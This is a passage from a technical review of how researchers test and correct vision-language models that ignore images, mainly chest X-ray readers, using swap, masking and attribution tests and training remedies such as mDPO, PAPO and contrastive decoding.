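If the model instead fills in the most likely X-ray and answers from that, as it might under Ahmed and colleagues' hypothesis, it will report 95% confidence in pneumonia because it has treated a guess about what the image shows as an observation.

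Poor-quality images can test whether a model detects the limits of its evidence. In Sharma and colleagues' study, radiologists used cautious wording such as "likely" in 84.1% of their readings of poor-quality X-rays and 44.2% of their readings of good ones. When the researchers blurred X-rays, MedGemma 1.5 detected the problem in 20% of cases and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking in all of them. At low resolution, the rates were 12% and 62% respectively.

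Even when people write it, cautious wording is an imperfect guide to whether a reading is correct. Of all the radiologists' readings, 23.0% were confident but disagreed with the original report, and 22.7% were cautious but agreed with it. Some of the original reports may have been wrong, since each came from a single reader.

### What radiologists gain from explanations

Radiologists can compare an explanation with the image, which should expose some invented findings. In a blind comparison by Sharma and colleagues, three radiologists rated reasoning about 300 chest X-rays from 1 to 5:

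| Source of the reasoning | Overall | Factual accuracy | Location of findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 4.81 | 4.88 | 4.88 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.14 | 4.19 | 3.79 |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 4.13 | 4.12 | 4.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.89 | 3.83 | 3.50 |

Location was the weakest point for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and their location scores were even lower on X-rays with disease. It therefore seems worth checking whether a finding is where the model places it. But a good rating does not show that the model used the image. MedGemma 1.5 had the best location score of the three models, yet in the masking test it often reported diseases whose usual location was blacked out.

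Explanations also affect the people who read them. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) introduced NV-Reason-CXR-3B, the specialised model that resisted misleading notes best in Lee and colleagues' tests. In a study, seeing the model's full reasoning made expert radiologists more confident, helped them check for errors and reduced the time they needed to finish reports. Help with checking is a benefit, but the increase in confidence is useful only if it is larger when the model is right than when it is wrong.

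The copier can raise a doctor's confidence without adding any evidence. A doctor knows that the notes are right 80% of the time, and the copier gives the same diagnosis as the note with 80% confidence. If the doctor treats the two as independent, she multiplies the note's odds of 4 to 1 by the copier's odds of 4 to 1 and gets 16 to 1, a 94% chance that the diagnosis is right. The true chance is still 80%, because the copier's answer came from the same note.

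## How to test whether a model uses an input

Anyone who can rerun a model on a changed input can test whether it uses that input, but some tests prove more than others. A text-only baseline shows only how well a model can score without the image. Removing or replacing the image shows whether the model's answers depend on having a proper image. Swapping in another patient's image shows whether they depend on the image's content. Hiding part of the original image shows whether they depend on the right part of it.

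Lotfinia and colleagues ran all of these tests on one set of 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Five of their eight systems were VLMs, and two were language models that received only the question. The eighth, RAD-DINO, received only the X-ray and was an image encoder with a simple classifier for each finding. In 452 questions, radiologists had marked the finding with a box, so the right answer was always Yes. Another 1,400 questions asked about findings that were present in 650 cases and absent in 750. The remaining 696 asked whether a sentence from a report matched the X-ray.

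### The text-only baseline

MedGemma-27B-text, one of the language models, beat two VLMs overall. It scored 91.8% on the block where every finding was present, so always answering Yes would have scored 100%. It did well there because it answered Yes to 92.6% of all the questions about whether a finding was present. On the 1,400 more evenly divided questions, it scored 46.4%, below the 53.6% that always answering No would have scored.

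*Balanced accuracy* removes the reward for a lucky default answer:

balanced accuracy = (share of Yes questions answered Yes + share of No questions answered No) / 2

A model that gives the same answer to every yes/no question has a balanced accuracy of 50%. LLaVA-Med-7B, which always answered Yes, had an ordinary accuracy of 59.7% on the questions about findings but a balanced accuracy of 50%. On the 1,976 questions that required the X-ray, the text-only model MedGemma-27B-text had a balanced accuracy of 53.0%, compared with 63.4% for Gemma-4-26B, the best vision-language model. The gap was 10.4 points on the questions that both models answered.

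Refusals can also distort a baseline. For 251 of the 696 sentence questions, MedGemma-27B-text produced a request for the image instead of an answer. Its overall score of 55.3% excludes unanswered questions, and counting them as wrong lowers it to 49.8%.

A good score from a baseline that doesn't see the images suggests that some questions can be answered without them, as in the benchmarks that B-Clean filters. It doesn't show that a VLM ignores its images.

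### Removing or replacing the image

*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* calls withholding the image the decisive test, because the question stays the same and any loss of accuracy must come from the missing image. This reasoning works when a model couldn't score well by giving the same answer every time. For example, a model that correctly reads a hundred different licence plates must be using the pictures. The reasoning works less well for yes-or-no questions. A model that declines to answer without an X-ray, as Gemma-4-26B did, loses all its accuracy on this test, even if it would answer Yes to every X-ray it was shown.

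Removing an input can also make a model seem to ignore it when it doesn't. The swap test showed that Qwen3-VL-32B uses X-rays, yet it kept 64.3% of its correct answers without an image. Lotfinia and colleagues also replaced every X-ray with random noise or with a photograph of a cat. The three VLMs that used X-rays then answered No whenever they answered a question about a finding, so they kept only the correct answers that had already been No, which were 25% to 41% of their correct answers. Gemma-4-26B responded to 1,562 of the cat pictures with "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest". Results like these show a model's default answer and how often it is right, but they don't show how the model reads an X-ray.

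The choice of replacement can change the conclusion. Zafar, Krishna Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a version with further training on medical image questions. The figures are accuracies on 400 questions:

| Model | Real image | Grey image | Image cut up and shuffled | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.5% | 43.5% | 43.8% | 34.5% |
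| With further medical training | 58.8% | 46.3% | 48.8% | 54.8% |

The further training may mainly have changed what the model does when it has no image. Without images, the further-trained model lost 4 points and the original lost 22, as the last column shows. With a grey image, the two models lost almost the same amount, 12.5 and 13 points, so the last column alone may overstate how much the training reduced the model's dependence on images.

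*Seeing without Looking* (2026) similarly reports that models fell to about chance without an image, but most stayed well above chance with a black or blurred one. In *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025), GPT-4o scored 70.3% with no image, 63.3% with an empty one and 26.6% with an unrelated one. The score with an unrelated image is the best sign of the three that GPT-4o was using pictures, because an unrelated image contains misleading evidence.

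The average loss also depends on the mix of questions. In *GeoPID* (2026), a blank image lowered models' scores by 3.9 points on science questions that could be answered from the text alone and by 35.4 points on questions that needed the diagram. For the same models, the average loss would be about 10 points if 80% of a benchmark's questions could be answered from the text alone, and about 29 points if only 20% could.

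Testers should compare final answers rather than full responses, because comparing full responses can exaggerate how sensitive a model is to an input. When Zafar and colleagues shuffled the images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's final answer stayed the same in 51.8% of cases, although its full response stayed identical in only 0.3%.

### Swapping in another patient's image

A swap keeps the input realistic, but the result depends on which new image is used. *PSF-Med* (2026) uses an X-ray from any other patient and treats a low rate of changed answers as a sign that the model relies on text. This can misjudge a model that reads X-rays well. If 10% of patients have a finding, two random patients differ on it in only 18% of cases (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), so a perfect reader would change only 18% of its answers, while an erratic model might change far more.

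Separating the swaps by label solves this. Hu, Li and Zhou (2022), in *SHAPE*, distinguished replacements from the same class and from a different class, because mixing them can hide opposite effects. Lotfinia and colleagues built their main test on the same distinction. They started with the questions about findings that a system had answered correctly, and calculated three figures:

- The *unrelated-image answer rate* (UAR) is the percentage of correct answers that stay the same when the new X-ray has the same label.
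- The *opposite-label flip rate* (OFR) is the percentage that change when the new X-ray has the opposite label.
- The *swap specificity premium* (SSP) is the difference between the two rates of change: SSP = OFR − (100 − UAR).

Suppose a model has a UAR of 78 and an OFR of 54. Out of 1,000 correct answers, 220 change when the label stays the same and 540 change when it reverses:

SSP = 54 − (100 − 78) = 54 − 22 = 32

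The subtraction removes the changes that any new picture would cause. The result can also be expressed in terms of accuracy. The model should keep its answer for a same-label X-ray and change it for an opposite-label one, so it is right on 78% of the first kind and 54% of the second. Its balanced accuracy on the new X-rays is therefore 66%, and the SSP is twice the difference between that figure and 50%.

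| System | UAR | OFR | SSP | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 | Uses the image |
| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 | Uses the image |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 | Uses the image |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 | Uses the image |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 | Unstable |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Ignores the image |
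| Both language models | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Ignores the image |

Some SSPs differ slightly from what the formula gives because the researchers calculated them only on questions that a system answered with all three X-rays. They set the rule for categorizing systems before running the opposite-label swap. A system uses the image if its SSP is above zero by more than chance would explain, ignores it if none of its correct answers change, and is unstable otherwise. Every system stayed in the same category on 1,380 questions from CheXpert, a collection of X-rays from another hospital.

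Neither rate is enough alone. A perfect reader would score 100 on both UAR and OFR, while LLaVA-Med-7B scores 100 on UAR but 0 on OFR.

The new X-rays matched the old ones only in the label for one finding, so anything that tends to accompany the finding could have caused the change, including chest drains and the other cues described earlier. One such cue is the direction of the X-ray beam, because sicker patients more often have portable scans taken from the front. When Lotfinia and colleagues kept only swaps between images with the same beam direction, the SSPs of the four systems that used the image ranged from 16 to 34, compared with 23 to 42 overall. The systems may have used the direction to some extent, although this smaller set also contained different questions. X-rays edited to differ only in the finding would be a stricter test, as long as the editing left no traces.

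An overall SSP can also hide large differences between diseases. The four systems changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers on pneumonia and consolidation when the label reversed. On atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, three of them changed only 2% to 6%.

A replacement image can also be so similar to the original that a model uses it but misses the difference. Zafar and colleagues swapped in similar-looking images that had a different correct answer. Models' scores fell by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks, compared with 48 to 61 points on general ones. Neglect of medical images may explain part of this gap, but two medical scans can also look much more alike than two everyday photographs.

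### Hiding the evidence

An answer that follows the label could still come from the wrong part of the picture. For the 452 X-rays with marked findings, Lotfinia and colleagues covered the marked region with a black rectangle and counted how many correct answers changed. Because a black rectangle is itself unusual on an X-ray, they also placed one of the same size elsewhere, first in a far corner and then at a matching position, usually the mirrored spot on the other side of the chest.

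| System | Changed, marked region hidden | Changed, corner hidden | Changed, matching position hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 5.6% | 15.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 3.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 9.8% | 13.5% |
| RAD-DINO | 6.3% | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B (25 answers) | 40.0% | 44.0% | 48.0% |

Mistral-Small-4-119B shows why the comparison is necessary. It had the highest rate in the first column, but its answers changed at least as often when the rectangle covered something irrelevant. The other four systems in the table depended more on the marked region than on either alternative. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the difference shrank to 4 points when the rectangle covered the matching position, so a test that used only the corner would have overstated how precisely the model locates disease.

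A system with a low rate in the first column may still use the image. RAD-DINO had the lowest rate of the four but the highest SSP. It may combine evidence from the whole X-ray or depend on cues outside the box. Some findings also had several boxes, and the rectangle covered only one. Two radiologists reviewed a sample of 120 boxes. One judged that only 58 covered the main location of the finding, and the other judged that only 47 did.

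Radiologists also read the same covered X-rays. The rectangle over the marked region changed 38.4% of one radiologist's correct answers but only 13.3% of another's. The rates for the three VLMs that used the image fell between these, at 21% to 28%. The radiologists were told to judge from the rest of the image if necessary, so their rates partly measure how much evidence remained outside the rectangle.

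Lotfinia and colleagues also checked whether confidence could replace this test. In all four systems that used the image, confidence was lower on average for correct answers that depended on the marked region than for those that didn't. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the averages were 82.3% and 93.5%. One likely reason is that low-confidence answers are easier to change. A user who trusted only the most confident answers would not be selecting for answers based on the marked region.

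### Comparing models with radiologists

A comparison with experts is useful only if its cases are well chosen. Lotfinia and colleagues had two radiologists answer 200 questions, half of them about findings that were absent. The radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the eight systems scored between 50% and 73%. The systems that used the image wrongly answered Yes in 40% to 49% of the cases where the finding was absent.

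On another set of 80 X-rays, every finding asked about was present. Three radiologists scored between 58.8% and 81.3%, MedGemma-27B-text scored 83.8% without seeing the X-rays, and LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% by always answering Yes. The researchers had chosen many of these cases because VLMs got them wrong, but the more basic flaw is that the set has no healthy cases, so a system that always reports disease is never marked wrong.

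### Measuring each input's share

Some researchers want a single number for how much each channel contributes. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, shuffle one channel among the test examples and measure the accuracy lost:

perceptual score = (normal accuracy − accuracy with the channel shuffled) / normal accuracy

For LXMERT, an older model that answers questions about photographs, shuffling the images lowered accuracy from 69.0% to 36.5%, which is a score of 47% when the drop is divided by the original accuracy. Shuffling the questions gave a score of 60%. The two scores add up to more than 100% because many answers need both the image and the question. Another version of the score divides the drop by the room for improvement over always choosing the most common answer.

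The score can expose a misleading improvement. CSS, a training method that adds altered examples, had the best accuracy of three methods on VQA-CP, the benchmark whose common answers differ between training and testing. On yes-or-no questions, shuffling the images lowered its accuracy only from 83.1% to 82.5%. Gat and colleagues suspected that the added examples had simply changed how often the model expected a Yes. They gave an older method the same new mix of answers without altering any image or question. Its overall accuracy rose from 52.2% to 57.5%, almost equal to the 57.9% for CSS.

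The perceptual score measures what a channel adds when all the others are present, so it can miss a channel whose information another one repeats. Hu and colleagues therefore use *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The players are the channels and the winnings are accuracy. With two channels, A and B:

Shapley value of A = ½ × [(accuracy with both − accuracy with B) + (accuracy with A − accuracy with neither)]

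They add a cooperation score:

cooperation = accuracy with both − accuracy with A − accuracy with B + accuracy with neither

Suppose three models all score 100% on yes-or-no questions when they have both channels, and guessing scores 50%:

| Model | A alone | B alone | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only A | 100% | 50% | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Can answer from either | 100% | 100% | 25 | 25 | −50 |
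| Needs both together | 50% | 50% | 25 | 25 | +50 |

The last two models have identical Shapley values, although one can answer from either channel alone and the other needs both. Only the cooperation score distinguishes them. If we removed one channel at a time, the model that can answer from either would perform just as well and would seem to use neither. In a real example from *Lluna* (2026), subtitles contributed almost nothing on average to a model's predictions but made the sound and the picture more useful.

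Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, object to using accuracy at all. A model may use an image and still misread it, in which case removing the image costs no accuracy. The same happens when a model correctly rejects a caption about a cat for a picture of a dog. If we delete the picture, the caption still doesn't match. Their method instead calculates how much each word and image patch moves the model's output, and adds up the sizes of these effects for each channel:

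share of text = total effect of text / (total effect of text + total effect of image)

Earlier work found that, among older models, CLIP used images and text about equally, while ALBEF leaned towards text and LXMERT towards images. *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) later reported that text contributed more than images in every VLM and task examined, although images mattered more when the models wrote explanations than when they gave answers.

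The method ignores the direction of each effect, so a patch that pushes towards the wrong answer counts as much as one that pushes towards the right answer. A model that reads the hospital's marker could have a large image share. The calculation also requires inputs with many words and patches blanked out, which are rare in normal use.

The way missing inputs are filled in can make an explanation credit evidence that doesn't exist. In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, Kamalov (2026) studied models that predict whether mild memory and thinking problems will become Alzheimer's dementia within three years. He hid up to four costly tests, such as brain scans and spinal fluid measurements, from the records of 307 people and filled the gaps in five ways. The hidden tests received 12% to 23% of the total Shapley attribution, and 28% to 45% when four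 tests were hidden. The model was responding to the filler values, and a clinician who saw a chart of these attributions might think the patient had had the scan.

### What attention maps leave out

Many papers use an *attention map*, which shows how much weight a model gave to each part of a picture, as evidence that the model looked at the right place. Attention multiplies each image token's *value*, the list of numbers it passes on, by the token's weight and adds up the results. The map shows only the weights, so it could show most of the weight on a tumour even if the values passed on from there did not distinguish it from healthy tissue.

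*Beyond Attention Maps* (2026) describes cases from scans of the liver, brain and breast in which the attention maps for a right answer and a wrong one were very similar. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, found that the deeper layers of several vision-language models gave more attention to the relevant part of a photograph than to the rest, even when the answer was wrong.

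Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, measured how tightly models' attention clustered within the image across 3,090 questions, and found almost no correlation with whether the answer was correct (0.001). Hiding the 30% of image patches that received the most attention still lowered accuracy, by 8.2 points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. But this shows that those patches mattered more than others only if hiding a different 30% lowers accuracy less.

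The most direct way to check an attention map is to compare it with the effect of covering each patch of the image. For the medical model MedGemma, *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.10 between the two on one set of chest X-rays and +0.06 on another. Several more elaborate heat maps did worse on the first set, at −0.18 to −0.28. Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a correlation of +0.14, but it hardly used the image, so its map agreed with an effect that was close to zero. An attention map can suggest which regions to test, but it is still necessary to cover them and measure the effect.

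### A short protocol

A hospital or developer can run the following checks without access to a model's internals:

1. Collect questions for which each possible answer is right about equally often, and ask the same question about images with different answers. Report balanced accuracy next to the scores of a text-only model and of every constant answer. Count refusals separately.
2. Repeat each question with a same-label image and an opposite-label image from other patients, and report the UAR, OFR and SSP. Calculate them separately for each disease, and for patients with and without any suspected cue, such as a chest drain.
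3. If experts have marked the evidence, cover it, then cover an equal area elsewhere, and compare how many answers change.
4. Add conflict cases. Keep the image and give the model a misleading note, then a reliable one, as in MC-CXR, and count how often each overturns a correct answer. The image swaps don't cover this, because a model that reads X-rays well without a note may still give way to a wrong one.
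5. Send some requests with no image and some with the wrong kind of image. Use the results to see whether the model reports the problem, and not to judge how it treats normal images.
6. Repeat the tests with local data, and again whenever the model, the prompt or the image-processing software changes.

The swaps need the most cases. Lotfinia and colleagues had about 1,200 correct answers, enough to estimate Gemma-4-26B's SSP to within about 3 points either way. With 300, the margin would be roughly 7 points, which is small enough to distinguish a model like Gemma-4-26B from one that ignores the image but too large to rank it against MedGemma-1.5-4B.

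## How to correct reliance on one input

Developers can correct a model that neglects an input by changing its training data, how it is trained or how it produces answers. Most remedies take these approaches because steering hidden states, described earlier, raised accuracy by less than 4 points.

### Breaking the link between cue and label

If a cue predicts the label in the training data, the most direct remedy is to change the data so that it no longer does. For questions about photographs, developers can pair each question with two similar images that have different answers. For medical images, they can show the model the rarer combinations of cue and label more often.

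Müller, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging*, used chest X-rays to test ways of preventing such reliance. Their training set had 10,400 X-rays of healthy women and 10,400 of men with fluid around the lungs, but only 546 of women with fluid and 546 of healthy men. In this set, knowing a patient's sex removes about 0.71 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about the diagnosis. Repeating each of the rarer X-rays about 19 times makes the four groups equal in size, so sex then gives no information about the diagnosis.

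The networks were tested on X-rays with the link between sex and fluid reversed, so that most of the women had fluid and most of the men did not. Rebalancing raised the AUC from 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.80.

Repeating the training examples that break the link between a cue and the answer requires labels for the cue and at least some such examples. It could not have fixed the early COVID-19 detectors, because their positive X-rays all came from one collection and their negative ones from another, which left no exceptions to repeat. Repetition also adds no new patients, so a large network may memorise the few exceptions.

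### Protecting the worst-off group

*Worst-group optimisation* changes the goal of training instead of the data. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a large group can outweigh a small one. Suppose 80% of pneumothorax patients have a chest drain. One network misses 5% of the cases with a drain and 30% of those without, or 10% overall. Another misses 12% and 15%, or 12.6% overall. Ordinary training favours the first network because its average error is lower. Worst-group optimisation minimises the error in whichever group has the highest, so it favours the second network, which is safer for untreated patients but misses more cases overall.

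The best-known version, Group DRO, requires training data that identifies each example's group. It has no effect once a network has memorised its training data, because the error is then zero in every group. It can also concentrate training on a group that is difficult only because many of its labels are wrong.

### Separating the disease from the cue

Another approach is to store information about the disease and the cue separately. The encoder turns each image into two sets of numbers. One set has to predict the disease and the other the cue, and training penalises any statistical dependence between them:

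training loss = prediction error + λ × dependence between the two sets

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. In an adversarial version, the encoder produces a single set of numbers, and a second classifier learns to predict the cue from them. Training changes the encoder so that this classifier fails.

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared these methods on chest X-rays, with sex as the cue, and on retinal scans, with simulated imaging noise as the cue. In both training sets, 95% of the images followed the link. The table gives AUCs, and "reversed" means that 95% of the test images broke the link:

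| Method | X-rays, no link | X-rays, reversed | Retinal scans, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial classifier | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Separation by distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| The same, with rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Separation by mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

On the X-rays, rebalancing alone did almost as well as the best combination. Separation helped more on the retinal scans, although the rebalancing result varied a lot between training runs. After rebalancing alone, a simple classifier could still predict the patient's sex from the disease features with 67% accuracy, compared with 54% when the researchers added separation. The AUCs barely differed, which again suggests a network can contain information about a cue without relying on it much.

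Neither cue was a real scanner's style. In a hospital, differences between scanners may correlate with differences between patients, which would make the two harder to separate.

Separation can also reduce accuracy when the link still holds. In the 2024 study, separation by mutual information raised the AUC on reversed X-rays from 0.46 to 0.88 but lowered it from 0.985 to 0.938 on X-rays like those in training. A disease may be linked to sex for biological reasons, as Müller and colleagues point out, and removing information about sex then discards real evidence.

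### Dropping a channel at random

When a network neglects a whole channel, developers can randomly remove the other channel during training. The earlier example with two perfectly reliable channels shows how this works. With ordinary training, channel A supplied 90% of the output because it was quicker to learn from. Suppose instead that a third of the examples arrive with both channels, a third with only A and a third with only B. Let a and b be the amounts the two channels contribute when the right answer is +1. Training then minimises:

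(1 − a − b)² + (1 − a)² + (1 − b)²

The minimum is at a = b = 2/3, so the two channels contribute equally. But if B is right only 75% of the time, the same kind of calculation gives contributions of 0.93 for A and 0.27 for B. The network learns something from B, but its output still follows A whenever they disagree.

The method is riskier for VLMs. If developers remove the image but keep the original answer as the target, they train the model to answer questions about pictures it hasn't received, which encourages mirages. The target should instead be a statement that the image is missing, an approach similar to the one OpenAI used to train GPT-5. Removing the clinical note and keeping the X-ray avoids the problem if the X-ray is enough to answer the question.

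### Rebalancing the gradients

*Gradient rebalancing* keeps all the channels but changes how quickly the network learns from each. A common method, OGM-GE, estimates which channel currently predicts the right answer best and shrinks the training steps for that channel's encoder so the others can catch up.

*The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (Kaffeza, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2026) tested several rebalancing methods on two collections of video clips labelled for the speaker's sentiment. On the smaller collection, ordinary joint training on text and video scored 74.4%, and the rebalancing methods scored between 73.5% and 75.5%. With sound and video but no text, ordinary training scored 54.9% and every rebalancing method did worse. On the larger collection, no method changed accuracy by more than 0.8 points.

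Kaffeza and colleagues argue that these methods mistakenly use how fast a channel fits the training data as a measure of how much it helps on new data. A channel may fit slowly because its information is hard to learn or because it has little to add. If it has little to add, larger training steps mostly help the network fit noise.

Vo, Fayek and Nguyen (2026), in *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning*, report a better result with a different measure. They train a separate linear probe on each encoder's features and enlarge the training steps for whichever encoder has the less accurate probe. Combined with OGM-GE, this method scored 71.5% on CREMA-D, a set of emotion-recognition clips with sound and video. That was 9.9 points above joint training, and OGM-GE alone accounted for about 7.5 of those points. On two sentiment datasets, where text alone is nearly enough, the combination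 did no better than the best existing method.

The two studies are compatible. Rebalancing seems to help when the slower channel has useful information that the model failed to learn in joint training, and sentiment data contain little such information. A developer can check for it by training each channel alone before rebalancing.

### Why rewarding correct answers may not teach a model to look

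Developers now train many VLMs by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several responses to a question, and training makes the better ones more likely:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of five responses are correct and earn a reward of 1, each correct response has an advantage of 1.22 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.82. A correct response gets the same 1.22 whether the model read the X-ray correctly or guessed from the wording of the question. Training can therefore raise accuracy by making the model better at guessing.

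Cohere Labs Community's *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* describes a possible example. Researchers gave a chest X-ray to a model that had been through reinforcement learning on text alone and asked whether the liver was normal. The model wrote that a chest X-ray was unsuitable for this, but then described a normal liver anyway.

In *Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026), reinforcement learning on medical images and questions raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 56.5% to 58.8%. But the share of answers that changed when the researchers altered the image fell from 48.2% to 39.8%.

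This is suggestive but not strong evidence that the training weakened the model's use of images. The accuracy gain is about nine of 400 questions, and the second measure counts any change of answer, including erratic ones. It is also unclear what the altered images were. *Beyond Accuracy* describes them as images from other questions, but the later paper by Zafar and colleagues gives matching figures and describes them as the original images cut up and shuffled. In the liver example, the model trained with images detected the mismatch and declined to answer.

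In a more informative experiment, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (*Same Reward, Different Skills*, 2026) trained two versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on geometry problems, one with the diagrams and one with grey rectangles in their place. On tests with real diagrams, training raised the first version's accuracy by 23.8 points and the second's by 12.5. In a 7-billion-parameter model, training with grey rectangles produced 78% of the gain from training with diagrams.

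The models trained on grey rectangles still used the diagrams in the test, since most of their improvement disappeared when the diagrams were removed. But they can't have learned that improvement from diagrams, because their training contained none. They also improved at reading a marked value from a plot by 13.8 points, almost as much as the models trained with diagrams (14.3 points). When training with real diagrams was extended to 400 steps, accuracy on the geometry problems rose from 17.5% to about 44%, but accuracy on a separate test of locating named points fell from 45.5% to about 41%.

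### Making the image necessary for the reward

Ye and colleagues propose training on tasks that a model cannot solve without using the image. They generated plots of labelled points and asked questions such as "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" Most plots had a counterpart with the same question but a different answer. Without the image, the untrained model was right only 0.3% of the time, so guessing earned almost no reward.

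The training kept the usual reward for correct, properly formatted answers. Accuracy rose from 42.5% to 87.5% on new plots with 20 points, more than in any training plot. Training on grey rectangles produced almost none of this gain. Adding a caption that answered the training question cut the gain by nearly two thirds, even though the images remained. This is good evidence that the model improved because it had to look at the images.

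The skill carried over to other tasks that involved reading coordinates. Medical images are a harder case because developers can't move a tumour as easily as a point on a plot. The task must also be learnable, because if all the model's answers to a question are wrong, they get the same reward and training has nothing to reinforce.

### Comparing the same answer under different images

Some methods instead change the training objective to reward dependence on the image. One of them, *mDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), modifies *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model to make the preferred of two answers to a question more likely relative to the other. The paper found that a small VLM scored about as well after DPO without any images in the training data as it did with them. The model could evidently learn the preferences from text alone. Li, Wen and colleagues' reweighting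 addresses the same problem in reward models.

The mDPO method adds a comparison in which only the image differs. It pairs the preferred answer with the original image and with a small random crop of it:

r(image) = β × log(probability of the answer after training / probability before training)

image loss = −log σ(r(original) − r(crop))

The constant β sets the scale, and σ is the function that turns a gap into a probability in the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose training makes the preferred answer ten times as likely with either image. The two values of r are then equal, and the image loss is 0.69, the same as before training. The model can lower this loss only by increasing the answer's likelihood with the original relative to its likelihood with the crop. It could do this while making the answer less likely overall, so another term discourages that.

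After mDPO, Bunny, a model with 3 billion parameters, hallucinated in 37.7% of its responses on one benchmark, compared with 58.9% after ordinary DPO. It also mentioned fewer of the objects in the pictures (67.4% instead of 74.1%), so some of the improvement may have come from saying less.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, applied a similar idea to reinforcement learning. Their method, PAPO, hides a large part of the image, for example 60% of its patches, and rewards the model when this changes the probabilities of its response:

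training objective = ordinary objective + γ × KL(probabilities with the full image, probabilities with the masked image)

KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and γ sets the weight of the KL term. The paper reports relative gains of 4.4% to 17.5%, the largest over a baseline whose training had collapsed. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 61.7% accuracy, up from 58.8% with GRPO, and a single counting test accounted for about 60% of that gain.

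A model can also exploit the extra term. KL has no upper limit, so the model can keep increasing the difference between its two sets of probabilities without answering better, and its performance may eventually collapse. PAPO therefore penalises the model for becoming too uncertain in either condition. Another problem is that some questions don't depend on the hidden part of the image. *SIVA-RL* (2026) found that masking only sometimes made the model's answers worse, so the type of alteration alone does not show whether the answer should change.

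A later paper by Zafar and colleagues, which introduced a medical model called CORAL, shows how a simple version of this reward can go wrong. They gave the model 1 point for a correct answer and 0.5 points for changing its answer when they swapped in a similar-looking image with a different recorded answer. Accuracy on 400 questions rose from 56.5% to 63.3%. But with shuffled images, CORAL kept its answer 69.8% of the time, compared with 51.8% for the original model, so it had not become more sensitive to images in general.

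The bonus has two weaknesses. The model earns it for any change in its answer, even from a right answer to a senseless one. The new image's recorded answer may belong to a different question, in which case the model's original answer could still be right. Zafar and colleagues also acknowledge that the training and test data overlapped, which may have inflated the accuracy gain.

Other methods reward the description of the image separately. *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (2026) gives a model's description to a second model that can't see the image, and rewards the description if the second model can answer from it. However, the first model may describe the image correctly and then ignore its own description, as *Beyond Where to Look* (2026) argues about rewards for perception in general.

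### Subtracting the answer given without the image

*Contrastive decoding* requires no training. The model scores each possible next word twice, with and without the image, and the software combines the scores:

corrected score = (1 + a) × score with the image − a × score without it

Suppose a model sees a blue banana. "Blue" scores 2.0 with the image and 0.5 without it, while "yellow" scores 2.2 and 2.0. The model would ordinarily answer "yellow". With a = 1, the scores become:

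blue: 2 × 2.0 − 0.5 = 3.5

yellow: 2 × 2.2 − 2.0 = 2.4

"Blue" now wins, because the image raised its score by much more.

The formula for adding up evidence shows what the correction does. Without the image, the score is the prior p_0, and with the image it is p_0 + e_V, where e_V is the evidence from the image. Substituting these gives:

(1 + a)(p_0 + e_V) − a p_0 = p_0 + (1 + a) e_V

The correction leaves the prior unchanged and multiplies the image evidence by 1 + a. This helps when the model has read the image correctly but given it too little weight. If the model has misread the image, the correction amplifies the mistake. For example, poor light might make a yellow banana look slightly green, so that "yellow" scores 3.0 with the image and 2.5 without it, while "green" scores 2.6 with the image and 0.5 without it. The uncorrected model correctly answers "yellow", but with a = 1 the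 correction raises "green" to 4.7 and "yellow" only to 3.5.

The second score often comes from a distorted image. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023) introduced a version that adds noise to the image. *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) covers a variant that removes the image.

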